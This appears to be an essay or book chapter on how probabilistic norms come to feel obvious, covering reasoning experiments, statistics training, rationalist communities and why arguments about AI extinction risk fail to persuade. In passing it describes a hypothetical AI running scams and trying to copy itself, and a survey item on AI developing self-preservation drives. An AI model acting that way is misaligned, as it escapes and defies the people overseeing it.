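Someone who has worked with probability for years seldom needs an argument for the conjunction rule. She reads the description of Linda and sees at once that "bank teller" must be the more probable answer. This is an intuition, a judgment that comes quickly and seems right before any reasoning. Most people who read about Linda also have an intuition, but it favours "feminist bank teller".

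The difference might come from practice, training in statistics, the standards people hold about how to think, or the culture in which they learned to answer questions. These are hard to separate in ordinary life because someone who likes questioning her own beliefs may also be more likely to take a statistics course and keep using what it taught.

### Practice

Suppose a study includes 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and one of these people, picked at random, is funny. The prior odds are 199 to 1 in favour of an accountant, so "clown" is the better guess only if being funny is more than 199 times as common among clowns as among accountants. If 90% of clowns and 20% of accountants are funny, the likelihood ratio is only 4.5, and the chance that the person is an accountant is about 98%, even though "clown" comes to mind first.

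Psychologists long assumed that people who answer "accountant" think of the clown first and then correct themselves. Wim De Neys and colleagues in Paris check this by asking each question twice, a method that Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. The participant first memorizes a pattern of four crosses in a small grid. While remembering it, she has about three seconds to answer the question, roughly the time it takes to read it and click. She then picks the pattern from four alternatives, sees the question again, and answers with no time limit. If her first answer is right, she probably didn't reach it by careful reasoning, since she had little time and was using some of her attention to remember the crosses.

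It turns out that people who finish with the right answer have usually given it the first time. More able people do correct their mistakes more often, but that is the smaller part of their advantage. Cognitive ability had a correlation of 0.44 with being right immediately and only 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer, as Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found in *The smart intuitor* (2020). (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

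In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018) asked people to answer some questions from the numbers alone and others from the stereotype alone. When the two conflicted, less able people had more trouble ignoring the stereotype, while more able people had more trouble ignoring the numbers. Thompson and colleagues suggested that for the more able people, "probabilities may be more intuitive than stereotypes".

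Such intuitions may develop through practice rather than come with general ability. *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Laura Charbit and colleagues gave problems like the one about the clown to more than 300 French pupils. The 17-year-olds gave more correct first answers than the 12-year-olds. Among the 12-year-olds, ability did not predict performance, and extra time did not help. Among the 17-year-olds, ability mainly predicted who would correct a wrong first answer, and was only weakly linked to being right immediately. We would expect this order if people first learn a rule, then apply it with effort, and only later apply it without effort. *From slow to fast logic* (Raoelison, Boissin and colleagues, 2021), which compared the same two school years, also found fewer correct first answers among the younger pupils.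 But older pupils differ from younger ones in more than practice, so these comparisons can't show that practice is the cause.

Experiments in which some people get an explanation and others don't are better evidence. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) used a problem that has nothing to do with probability. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The right answer is 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The training group tried two or three problems of this kind and read a few lines of explanation after each, while the control group tried the same problems without the explanations. In the first experiment, correct first answers rose by 30 percentage points in the training group and 12 in the control group. In the second, they rose by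 46 and 6 points.

Later experiments in Paris applied the same design to two probabilistic norms. In these, 101 people worked on base-rate problems and 100 on conjunction problems. The table shows how often first answers were correct and includes the second bat-and-ball experiment for comparison.

| | Trained, before | Trained, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 8% | 54% | 5% | 11% |
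| Base rates | 27% | 75% | 40% | 46% |
| Conjunction rule | 16% | 60% | 15% | 18% |

So a few paragraphs of plain English can change many people's first answers within a single session. *Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) replicated the effect with 147 French speakers and all three kinds of problem. Some of the effect was still present two months later, when Boissin and colleagues retested 34 of their 47 trained participants. On the bat-and-ball problems, 40% of first answers were correct, down from 58% just after training.

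However, the training did not carry over to other kinds of problem. Training on the bat and ball did not help people with other trick questions, such as what place you are in after you overtake the runner in second place. Training on base rates did not help with the conjunction rule, and training on the conjunction rule did not help with base rates. Nor did training work for everyone. About a third of the trained participants in the second bat-and-ball experiment kept giving wrong answers, and *Boosting debiasing*, which reports a test of repeated training on 120 adults, also starts from the observation that a single session leaves a sizeable group unchanged.

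It is also unclear whether the people who improved had understood the rule. Boissin and colleagues worried that their participants had only learned to halve the tempting answer, so they added a harder problem. A bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. Halving the tempting 60 cents gives 30 cents, but one ball costs 15. Correct first answers to this problem rose by 23 points with training and 6 without, so at least some people had learned more than halving. The probability problems had no comparable check. Someone who had learned only to pick the bigger group would get every base-rate problem right, and someone who had learned to avoid any answer containing "and" would never violate the conjunction rule. A good test would include a case in which the description should outweigh the group sizes, such as a pregnant person picked from a group of 995 men and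 5 women.

Critics have found shortcuts of this kind behind other apparent intuitions about logic. People rate a conclusion as more believable when it follows from the premises, even when told to ignore logic, and some psychologists took this as a sign that people sense logical validity. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which ratings also rose for invalid arguments whose conclusions matched the wording of the premises. One example was: if the tumour disappears then the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; therefore the tumour disappeared. This is invalid because something else might have cured the cancer. People are also less confident when they break a rule, which researchers often interpret as a dim awareness of the error. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) suggests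 that, in conjunction problems, confidence may instead fall because the answers on offer are closer in plausibility. However, *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* concludes that people can take in the structure of a base-rate problem without deliberating.

This dispute matters a great deal for theories of reasoning but less for explaining why a norm feels obvious. A habit of picking the bigger group and a real grasp of base rates both produce a quick answer, and the person answering may not be able to tell which one she is relying on.

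### Training in statistics

Studying for a degree takes years, and its effects seem to spread to other problems, unlike those of the minutes-long explanations in these experiments. In *Teaching Reasoning* (1987), the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Geoffrey Fong, Darrin Lehman and Patricia Cheng argued that even brief teaching of abstract rules can change how people reason about everyday life. Part of their evidence came from testing graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry on both everyday and scientific questions. After two years, the psychology and medical students had improved greatly at reasoning about chance and about flawed comparisons. They and the law students had also improved at reasoning with "if" and "only if", while the chemistry students had not improved at any of these kinds of reasoning.

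A typical question concerns a traveller who has a superb meal at a restaurant, goes back, and is disappointed. People without statistical training tend to suggest that the chef has left or that her expectations were too high. Someone with training is more likely to say that few restaurants are superb every night, so a superb first meal was probably a lucky one. Fong, David Krantz and Nisbett tested whether students would think this way outside the classroom. They telephoned students in a statistics course, pretending to run a survey about sport, and asked among other things why baseball's best new player usually does worse in his second season. Students called at the end of the course mentioned chance more often than those called at the beginning.

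The chemists' results suggest that mathematics alone is not enough. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports a similar pattern among undergraduates, with students of social science improving more in statistical reasoning during college than students of natural science or the humanities. Psychologists and doctors are trained to study people, who vary, so they have to keep asking whether a difference between two groups is real. A chemist can often repeat a reaction and get the same result. This could explain the pattern, but students also choose their subjects, and those who choose psychology may have been readier to learn this way of thinking.

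None of these studies tested whether students came to accept the rules or merely to use them. A statistics lecturer proves Bayes' theorem, sets exercises on it and marks down students who ignore it, but doesn't present it as one side of a debate. After a few years of this, the theorem would probably seem obvious to students.

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence that some of this training also makes people more accurate. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a contest in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on political events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some of their forecasters to a course in probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour. It taught them, for example, to start with the base rate in similar cases and to average several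 estimates. A 2016 analysis by Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Mellers and Tetlock found that, over the four years, those who took the course had errors 6% to 11% lower than those who did not.

They measured error by the Brier score, which uses the same squared distance from the truth as the accuracy argument for probabilism. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that then happens has an error of 0.3², or 0.09. Cutting this by a tenth gives 0.081, the error of a forecaster who said 71.5%. That is a small gain on any one question, but the training took only an hour to read. The result partly answers Hardman's complaint that he saw little evidence of the standard norms helping people with real problems. But the course contained advice of several kinds, so we can't credit the whole gain to the norms. The volunteers had also signed up to state probabilities, so they didn't find the exercise strange.

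### Standards for good thinking

Some people accept more readily than others that evidence should shift their beliefs, whatever they have studied. The psychologist Jonathan Baron calls the relevant disposition actively open-minded thinking. It means looking for reasons why a favoured conclusion might be wrong, weighing evidence fairly whichever side it supports, and being no more confident than the search justifies. Researchers measure it by asking whether people agree, for example, that they should consider evidence against their beliefs or that changing one's mind is a sign of weakness.

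Most of these questions are about what people in general should do, so a high score shows that a person endorses a standard for everyone, herself included, but not that she meets it. Someone who endorses this standard is already close to accepting conditionalization, because she agrees that evidence should change her beliefs and needs only Bayes' theorem to work out by how much. Someone who admires standing by a belief under pressure will find the theorem less natural, as will someone who thinks, like some participants in Cusimano and Lombrozo's studies, that loyalty can justify believing in a friend's innocence.

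Holding the standard does predict some behaviour. In three studies that Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Mellers published in 2013, people estimated uncertain quantities after gathering as much information as they liked. Those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking gathered more information and made better estimates. Measures of grit and of enjoyment of thinking did not predict accuracy. In the forecasting tournament, open-minded thinking predicted accuracy only weakly.

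A high score on actively open-minded thinking does not simply mean that a person thinks in probabilities. *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?* compares people who judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises by estimating how likely it is with people who look for a single counterexample. The second group scored higher on a combined standardized measure of intelligence, cognitive reflection and actively open-minded thinking (0.44 against −0.10). Looking for a counterexample is the right method when the question is what strictly follows, so the more open-minded reasoners were better at meeting the standard the question called for, which in this case was not probabilistic.

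The inclination to check one's first answer also matters, though the two-response experiments could make it look less important than it is. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave 4,407 people eight trick questions. When participants learned which ones they had got wrong and tried those again, their average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9. Their original scores predicted their choices about delay and risk, and their answers to non-mathematical trick questions, better than their revised scores did. Because the difference between the two scores depends partly on who checks without being told to, this suggests that checking is a trait distinct from skill with numbers.

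But checking does not always lead people to the standard norm. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, more reflective participants were more likely to give up the rule of independence when it conflicted with their choices.

People also apply these standards when they judge each other. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* reports that people rate a deliberate thinker more highly than an intuitive one even when the two are equally accurate. Tomas Ståhl, Maarten Zaal and Linda Skitka reported in 2016 that some people regard relying on logic and evidence as a moral virtue and harshly judge those who fall short of it. Such a person would see a listener who ignores a base rate as morally at fault as well as mistaken.

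### Reasoning from premises one cannot vouch for

To solve a textbook probability problem, the reader has to take a premise on trust, such as that 1% of people are ill or that the pool contains 30 engineers. Anyone who has been to school has done this hundreds of times and hardly notices it, but those who haven't do notice and object.

In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. One man replied that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that people like him spoke only of what they had seen. Another thought an old man who had travelled and seen a white bear might be worth believing. Villagers with even a little schooling usually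 said "white".

The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found the same thing in Liberia. Scribner described a Kpelle farmer who was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer. Asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man, the farmer said he couldn't answer because he had never met him. Scribner and Cole later studied the Vai, another Liberian people. Many Vai men learn to read and write their own script at home, so Scribner and Cole could separate the effects of schooling from those of literacy. Schooling made people more likely to answer from the premises, but knowing the Vai script made little difference. So the habit seems to come from the classroom, where teachers who already know the answers ask pupils about things they have never seen.

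The Kpelle farmer was reasoning well enough when he refused to answer. He could answer only about men he knew, and he did not know Mr Smith, so he could not answer. He had declined to treat the speaker's word as true for the sake of the question. Scribner noticed that when people did accept the premises and argue from them, they nearly always reached the right conclusion. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that unschooled adults in Brazil could reason accurately from unfamiliar premises when asked to imagine that these described a distant planet. This evidence counts against Luria's conclusion that the villagers had not yet learned to reason abstractly, because a change of setting should not have supplied an ability they lacked.

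Stupple and Ball (2014), in *The intersection between Descriptivism and Meliorism in reasoning research*, recall a circularity that affects all tests of this kind. To judge whether someone has reasoned correctly, we must assume that she understood the question as we meant it, but to judge whether she understood it, we must assume that she reasoned correctly. Students at Western universities misread questions too. Many take "some" to mean "some but not all", and replacing it with "at least one and possibly all" made standard answers more common in one experiment.

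These problems were about deduction, so applying the results to probability takes a further step. But a person who won't say what colour the bears are is unlikely to use a stranger's figures about an unfamiliar disease to say how probable it is that a patient has it. Refusing isn't obviously wrong, either. Luria's villagers were answering questions from Soviet visitors while the state was forcing farmers into collectives, and it was sensible not to vouch for things they couldn't check.

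### Whether a rule that feels obvious is right

Familiarity can make a claim feel obvious even when it is false. People often believe a probabilistic norm because it feels obvious to them, and this is not a good reason. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely various statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The students grew more confident in the statements that were repeated in every session, whether they were true or false. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition makes a false statement seem truer even to people who know the fact that contradicts it.

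The bat-and-ball problem shows how convincing a wrong intuition can be. People answer 10 cents "quickly and confidently", as Meyer and colleagues put it. After a few lines of explanation, many of them answer 5 cents just as quickly. The explanation in that experiment was correct, but it came with a plain statement that the usual answer was wrong. A confident explanation of a bad rule might have persuaded some of them too.

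To get better evidence, Stupple and Ball suggest studying how people's reasoning changes when they have plenty of opportunity to practise, and giving some weight to the standards they settle on. In the second experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 7% of the control group worked out the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem after repeated attempts, though nobody had explained it to them. Their change of mind is better evidence for the answer than the larger change in the training group, because they had no teacher to agree with. As in the disease problem, though, the answer is right because of the arithmetic.

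An economist who has taught the conjunction rule and the sure-thing principle for twenty years may find them equally obvious. She can prove the conjunction rule to a doubter by counting, but she has no such proof that the prizes for tickets 12 to 100 should not matter to someone who cares about regret.

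## Communities that share the norms, and how they misjudge listeners

Every year, an economist who teaches probability meets students who don't yet accept what she finds obvious. Someone who learned the same norms among friends who already held them may seldom meet such people. Many of the people who first warned that AI could cause human extinction were in this second position, because they learned to reason in probabilities on the same websites where they argued about AI.

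### Essays written to win a hearing for AI risk

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded an institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to speed up the creation of AI more intelligent than people. Its focus moved to the risks of such AI some years later. In 2006 he began writing about reasoning on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, where readers could publish their own essays. The first essay in LessWrong's *Article summaries* is "The Martial Art of Rationality", which presents rationality as a technique that people can train. By the end of 2009 Yudkowsky had written hundreds more, on subjects including Bayes' theorem, the conjunction rule and the Allais problem, where he sided with Savage.

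He explained his purpose in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009). He argued that many causes gain when people reason better, because "it takes a little more rationality than usual to see their case". His examples included atheism and marijuana legalization, and he called his institute an unusually extreme case. After its work had bogged down for years, he turned to "creating rationalists". On this view, people unmoved by the argument about AI needed to reason better. That may have been true of some of them, but it is also a tempting conclusion for anyone whose argument has failed to persuade.

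Yudkowsky's essays on AI came to depend on his essays about reasoning. People kept telling him that they had found the one simple goal to give a superintelligent machine so that everything would turn out fine. He planned to answer them on 31 October 2007, but in *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, published that December, he said he had spent more than a month writing the essays that readers would need first. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he described an optimization process as one that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and added that this might seem obvious to people who had been following the blog.

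People who followed the blog still disagreed about AI. In 2008 Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would outstrip the rest of the world. Hanson expected growth to spread across many firms and machines, perhaps beginning with computer emulations of human brains. Both knew Bayes' theorem well, but neither persuaded the other.

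The ideas also spread through personal contact. In *Will AI end everything?*, the researcher Katja Grace recalls that on her first day in America, in 2008, a stranger named Anna Salamon took her in and told her to drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. In 2012 Salamon and others from the same circle founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning in workshops and did not officially favour any cause.

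That changed in December 2016. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, announced that the Center cared about AI safety in particular and would concentrate on people who might help with it. These were researchers and students in machine learning, effective altruists, and what she called "rationality geeks". She did not want to spread the Center's own opinions about AI, because she thought that nobody yet had opinions good enough to copy. The Center would instead teach people to think more accurately, which she called "Brier boosting", after the Brier score. (A commenter pointed out that a lower Brier score is better.)

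Several readers thought these two aims would conflict. One commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* feared that people would face stronger pressure to accept the community's view of AI instead of forming their own. Another had enjoyed a workshop and was "100% behind rationality as a project", but had gone partly because the Center seemed separate from Yudkowsky's institute, whose work on AI the commenter doubted. When Zolayvar (2016) posted a one-sentence description of the new aim for discussion, Salamon suggested "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and said she hadn't worked out how to say it clearly.

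### The working habits of effective altruists

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them now rank AI risk above more familiar causes such as climate change. One member, who had often seen these priorities bemuse outsiders, wrote an essay to explain why they seem so strange when their premises are modest. The philosopher William MacAskill bases the case for focusing on the distant future on three claims: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people alive today can affect the world they will live in. The member thought all three claims were reasonable, and that the priorities seem strange because of how effective altruists reason from them.

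The essay describes four habits. Members put a number on almost any question they think important, even if they have to make the number up. They think speculative reasoning is worth the time. They trust the resulting credences enough to let them influence what they do. Finally, if a speculative argument would commit all of their resources to one cause, they suspect that something has gone wrong.

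If a guest at a party asks how likely aliens are to invade in the next two weeks, most people would say that it won't happen and change the subject. An effective altruist might start from the chance of winning a lottery and work down to an estimate. The usual arguments for probabilism don't require this, because they leave open when it is useful to write credences down.

Writing probabilities down can also expose errors. The essay borrows an example from a blogger who would give a 98% chance that California will still be a US state in 2100, and also a 98% chance that the United States will still exist. California can't be a US state unless the United States exists, so these two numbers imply no chance that the country survives without California. This error is easy to fix once noticed. But a question about the distant future is logically connected to so many others that the blogger doubted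 people could avoid such errors without a good sense of all the possibilities.

If the essay is right, a person can accept every probabilistic norm and still find effective altruists odd. Its author thinks that people who put climate change ahead of AI assign the two catastrophes different probabilities and also see a difference in kind between measurements of a process already under way and arguments about a machine that nobody has built. In the essay's thought experiment, a company catches an AI with the abilities of a 15-year-old running scams and trying to copy itself elsewhere. The author predicts that far more effective altruists would then support putting everything into AI safety, even if the expected value of doing so were no higher than it is now. If so, something other than expected value is holding them back now.

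One reader objected that made-up numbers are useful, because people have to decide what to do anyway and already rely on a vague sense of how likely things are, and an explicit number gives them something to check. Another doubted that only effective altruists hold back from ideas that sound both speculative and extreme, since nearly everyone dismisses them. This reader also thought that a Bayesian could justify holding back, because few people have examined a speculative argument closely and there is a good chance that somebody will later find a flaw in it. The author replied that if the stakes are high enough, even a heavily discounted argument comes out ahead, so this can't be what stops people. A third reader complained that the essay treated everyone in the movement as focused on the distant future, when many are not. That criticism is fair, since the essay rests on one member's impressions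 and no survey.

Another comment came from someone new to this type of argument. Other members had told them that it was irrational to care about making people happy but not about creating happy people, because someone with those preferences would accept a series of trades that left them worse off. Were the imagined trades really like the moral question? If so, did they prove the view irrational? And if the view was irrational, was that a reason to give up a moral conviction? People who have used such arguments for years may no longer notice that they are assuming an answer to each question.

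### Why speakers overestimate their listeners

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognize about half of the songs, but listeners recognized only 3 out of 120. A person tapping "Happy Birthday" can hardly avoid hearing the melody in her head, while the listener hears a series of knocks.

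The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber had named this problem the curse of knowledge in 1989. People who know something tend to overestimate how much others know or can follow. In their experiment, one group forecast the earnings of real companies from past figures. Others learned what the companies had actually earned, and had money at stake in predicting the first group's forecasts. They would have done best to ignore what they had learned, but their predictions were too close to the true earnings. When people traded on such predictions in a market, the bias fell by about half but did not disappear. So an incentive to judge correctly what others don't know is not always enough to make people do it.

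Neither experiment involved probabilistic norms, but the same thing could easily happen with them. If an AI safety researcher tells her brother that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, the statement sounds like a warning to her because she has so often multiplied probabilities by losses as large as extinction. Her brother lacks this habit, so he doesn't hear the 10% as a warning.

Yudkowsky described a similar problem in more detail in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, posted on 22 October 2007 (*[SEQ RERUN] Expecting Short Inferential Distances*). Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and what the speaker wants to show. Yudkowsky imagined a biologist telling someone that evolution is the simplest explanation of the facts. The biologist considers this a very strong argument because he knows the long history of simple theories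 defeating complicated ones. A listener who doesn't know that history finds it only mildly interesting and concludes that the biologist is infatuated with a theory, while the biologist concludes that the listener is an idiot. Yudkowsky thought that explainers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more.

He traced the mistake to prehistory. In a band of at most 200 people without writing, everyone shared the same background knowledge, so a person who found a new oasis had to explain where it was but never what an oasis was. Anyone who said something with no obvious support was probably lying or foolish. This story is plausible, but the essay gives no evidence for it. The practical advice doesn't depend on it, since Newton's tappers would need the same advice whatever caused their mistake.

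The researcher's remark to her brother depends on at least four ideas that may be new to him. A person can have a degree of belief in something that has never happened. That degree can be a number. A small probability can matter more than a large one if the loss is big enough. And software could cause such a loss. If he looks doubtful, she will probably explain more about the software, because that is what she works on. But he might accept everything she tells him about it and still think 10% means "probably not".

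Teachers of clear thinking make this mistake too. One reader of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* thought the mission statement had so much jargon that they would have been less inclined to come back if it had been their first contact with the Center. The Center had linked some of the terms to explanations, but the reader thought this still left newcomers with too much work.

People can also use inferential distance as an excuse. One LessWrong reader concluded that when an expert's argument seems to have gaps or sounds ridiculous, inferential distance is a much more likely cause than a flaw in the argument. That is good advice for a student reading a physics textbook, where nearly all the arguments are sound, but not for subjects on which experts disagree, because some of those experts must be wrong. The advice also assumes that people who follow all the steps will accept the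 conclusion. Learning more about a norm can instead lead people to reject it, as some people at Osnabrück did with the sure-thing principle after reading Allais's argument.

### Whether listeners lack norms or concepts

Perhaps the brother is comfortable with small risks but can't see how software could kill everyone. If so, the obstacle is his understanding of AI, and lessons in probability wouldn't help him. One way to test this is to look at people who already know the norms. If not knowing the norms were the main obstacle, these people should quickly take the risk seriously once they hear about it.

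The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, described how his views had changed in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He explained that any large issue has layers of argument. The first layer contains the objections that occur to people when they start to think about the issue, the second the usual replies, the third the replies to those, and so on. He wrote that until recently almost all his own objections to AI risk had been from the first layer.

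In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released. He suspects this was because he said little that Yudkowsky hadn't heard before, though there were also problems with the sound. His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill people. That argument is about what kind of thing an AI is, and doesn't depend on any view about probability. Gowers accepts reasoning by expected value. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save an expected eight million lives or more, a thousandth of the world's population.

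Gowers also had a motive for not looking into AI risk. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a great effort to prevent it. For similar reasons he had once avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. He stayed away from the subject of AI risk because he saw what a moderate probability would oblige him to do, which is close to the opposite of failing to see why it matters. He started reading about AI risk because he had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, and he remains too uncertain to recommend a particular view.

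An objection can be right even if it has a well-known reply. Gowers asks only that people who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons learn the replies and have answers to them. Yudkowsky's side then has to respond to those answers.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is another listener who knows the norms, having explained Bayes' theorem and expected utility in a popular book in 2021. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) complains of "a surprising amount of trouble" in getting an argument across to him. Alexander argues that each generation of AI has been more intelligent than the last, that this will continue, and that AI will at some point be more intelligent than people. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad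 at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that the models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and that Pinker has repeatedly underestimated how much the next model would improve. Their disagreement is about intelligence, and Pinker has kept a different concept of it from Alexander's through years of explanation.

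New facts about AI can make people worry about it even if their norms about probability stay the same. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president about existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained that mathematicians could see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of AI development was a reason to be very worried. They had watched AI advance in their own subject, and they are unlikely to have all just learned to take small probabilities seriously.

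These are a few prominent people. The best survey evidence comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), in which 111 people with training or experience in AI reported how well they knew four ideas from AI safety.

| Idea | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
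| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI that becomes more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to seek certain things, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

People who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

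The evidence for this is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey, and they alone could account for part of the pattern. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. A person can also have an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

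Field also tested whether explaining the danger changed people's opinions. Each participant read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings were not clearly more persuasive than the news article. If people were unconvinced only because they lacked a few concepts, we might expect a bigger effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, which is very little time if the listener has many steps of reasoning to follow, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey.

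Two of the survey's results are relevant to probabilistic norms, although it contained no questions about them. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They apparently thought that a risk can be smaller than people claim and still deserve attention, which is the step the researcher's brother does not take.

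In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price states the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He calls this rule familiar from aviation and zoo-keeping, and argues that well-qualified commentators have often overlooked it in public discussion of AI. So knowing the norms does not guarantee that someone will apply them to AI. Still, for Gowers and Pinker the main obstacle seems to have been their view of AI. The same may not hold for non-specialists, who may find both the norms and the machines unfamiliar.

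### Agreement inside a selected group

Suppose a thousand people read a series of essays, and the hundred who find the style of argument convincing stay to form a community. They will agree about how to reason, but they would agree just as much if the essays were wrong, because the people who disagreed left. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's confidence in the essays.

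There are signs of this kind of selection around LessWrong. One reader who praised *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* could not remember a time before caring about rationality, and credited a neuroscientist father who had always reasoned with them. This reader already half understood the idea and got a name for it from the essay. People also left. After the Center's announcement in 2016, a lawyer who had attended one of its first workshops and worked on homelessness said they would probably stop donating. Every such departure raises agreement among those who remain, even though nobody has changed their mind.

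The lawyer worried more specifically that if the Center's staff worked and socialized mostly with people who gave priority to AI risk, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that priority. People working on climate change can check the average global temperature to judge their progress, but people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have no such measure, so they could go wrong for years without finding out. Others replied that the community had also helped to start companies unrelated to AI and had supported many other causes. This shows that its methods were useful for more than one purpose, but it doesn't give people working on AI risk a way to measure their progress.

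People who share the norms can still disagree widely about AI risk. A listener's comment on the website of the podcast The Studies Show quotes results from a forecasting tournament that included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of putting probabilities on events. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the median for experts on AI was 3.9%. The two groups read each other's reasons and worked in teams, but their estimates hardly converged. So thinking in probabilities, even with great skill, does not by itself lead people to worry about AI.

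Members of the community have argued about how readily they agree with one another. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* questioned how much weight other members should give to Yudkowsky's credences. After a long discussion, its author concluded that the claim should be either defended more fully or dropped. When Grace published her talk on how she estimates the risk, the most common response was that it had helped people feel they could think about the question themselves instead of deferring to others. That is to her credit, but it suggests that many of them had been deferring. If a hundred people adopt one person's estimate, their agreement adds little evidence to that person's own judgement.

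Agreement from outside the community is stronger evidence than agreement within it. The 42 mathematicians reached their view partly by watching what AI did in their own field, but they are the Fellows who chose to sign, and it is not known how many other Fellows saw the same progress and were not alarmed. Gowers's agreement is less independent, because he organized his thoughts with the help of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and he warns readers that much of his post repeats their arguments.

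## Putting a number on an event that has never happened

Until recently, most estimates of p(doom) circulated among people used to reading them. In September 2026, one reached millions of people who weren't used to reading such estimates.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced his resignation on X, writing that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

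Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how a later model might kill everyone.

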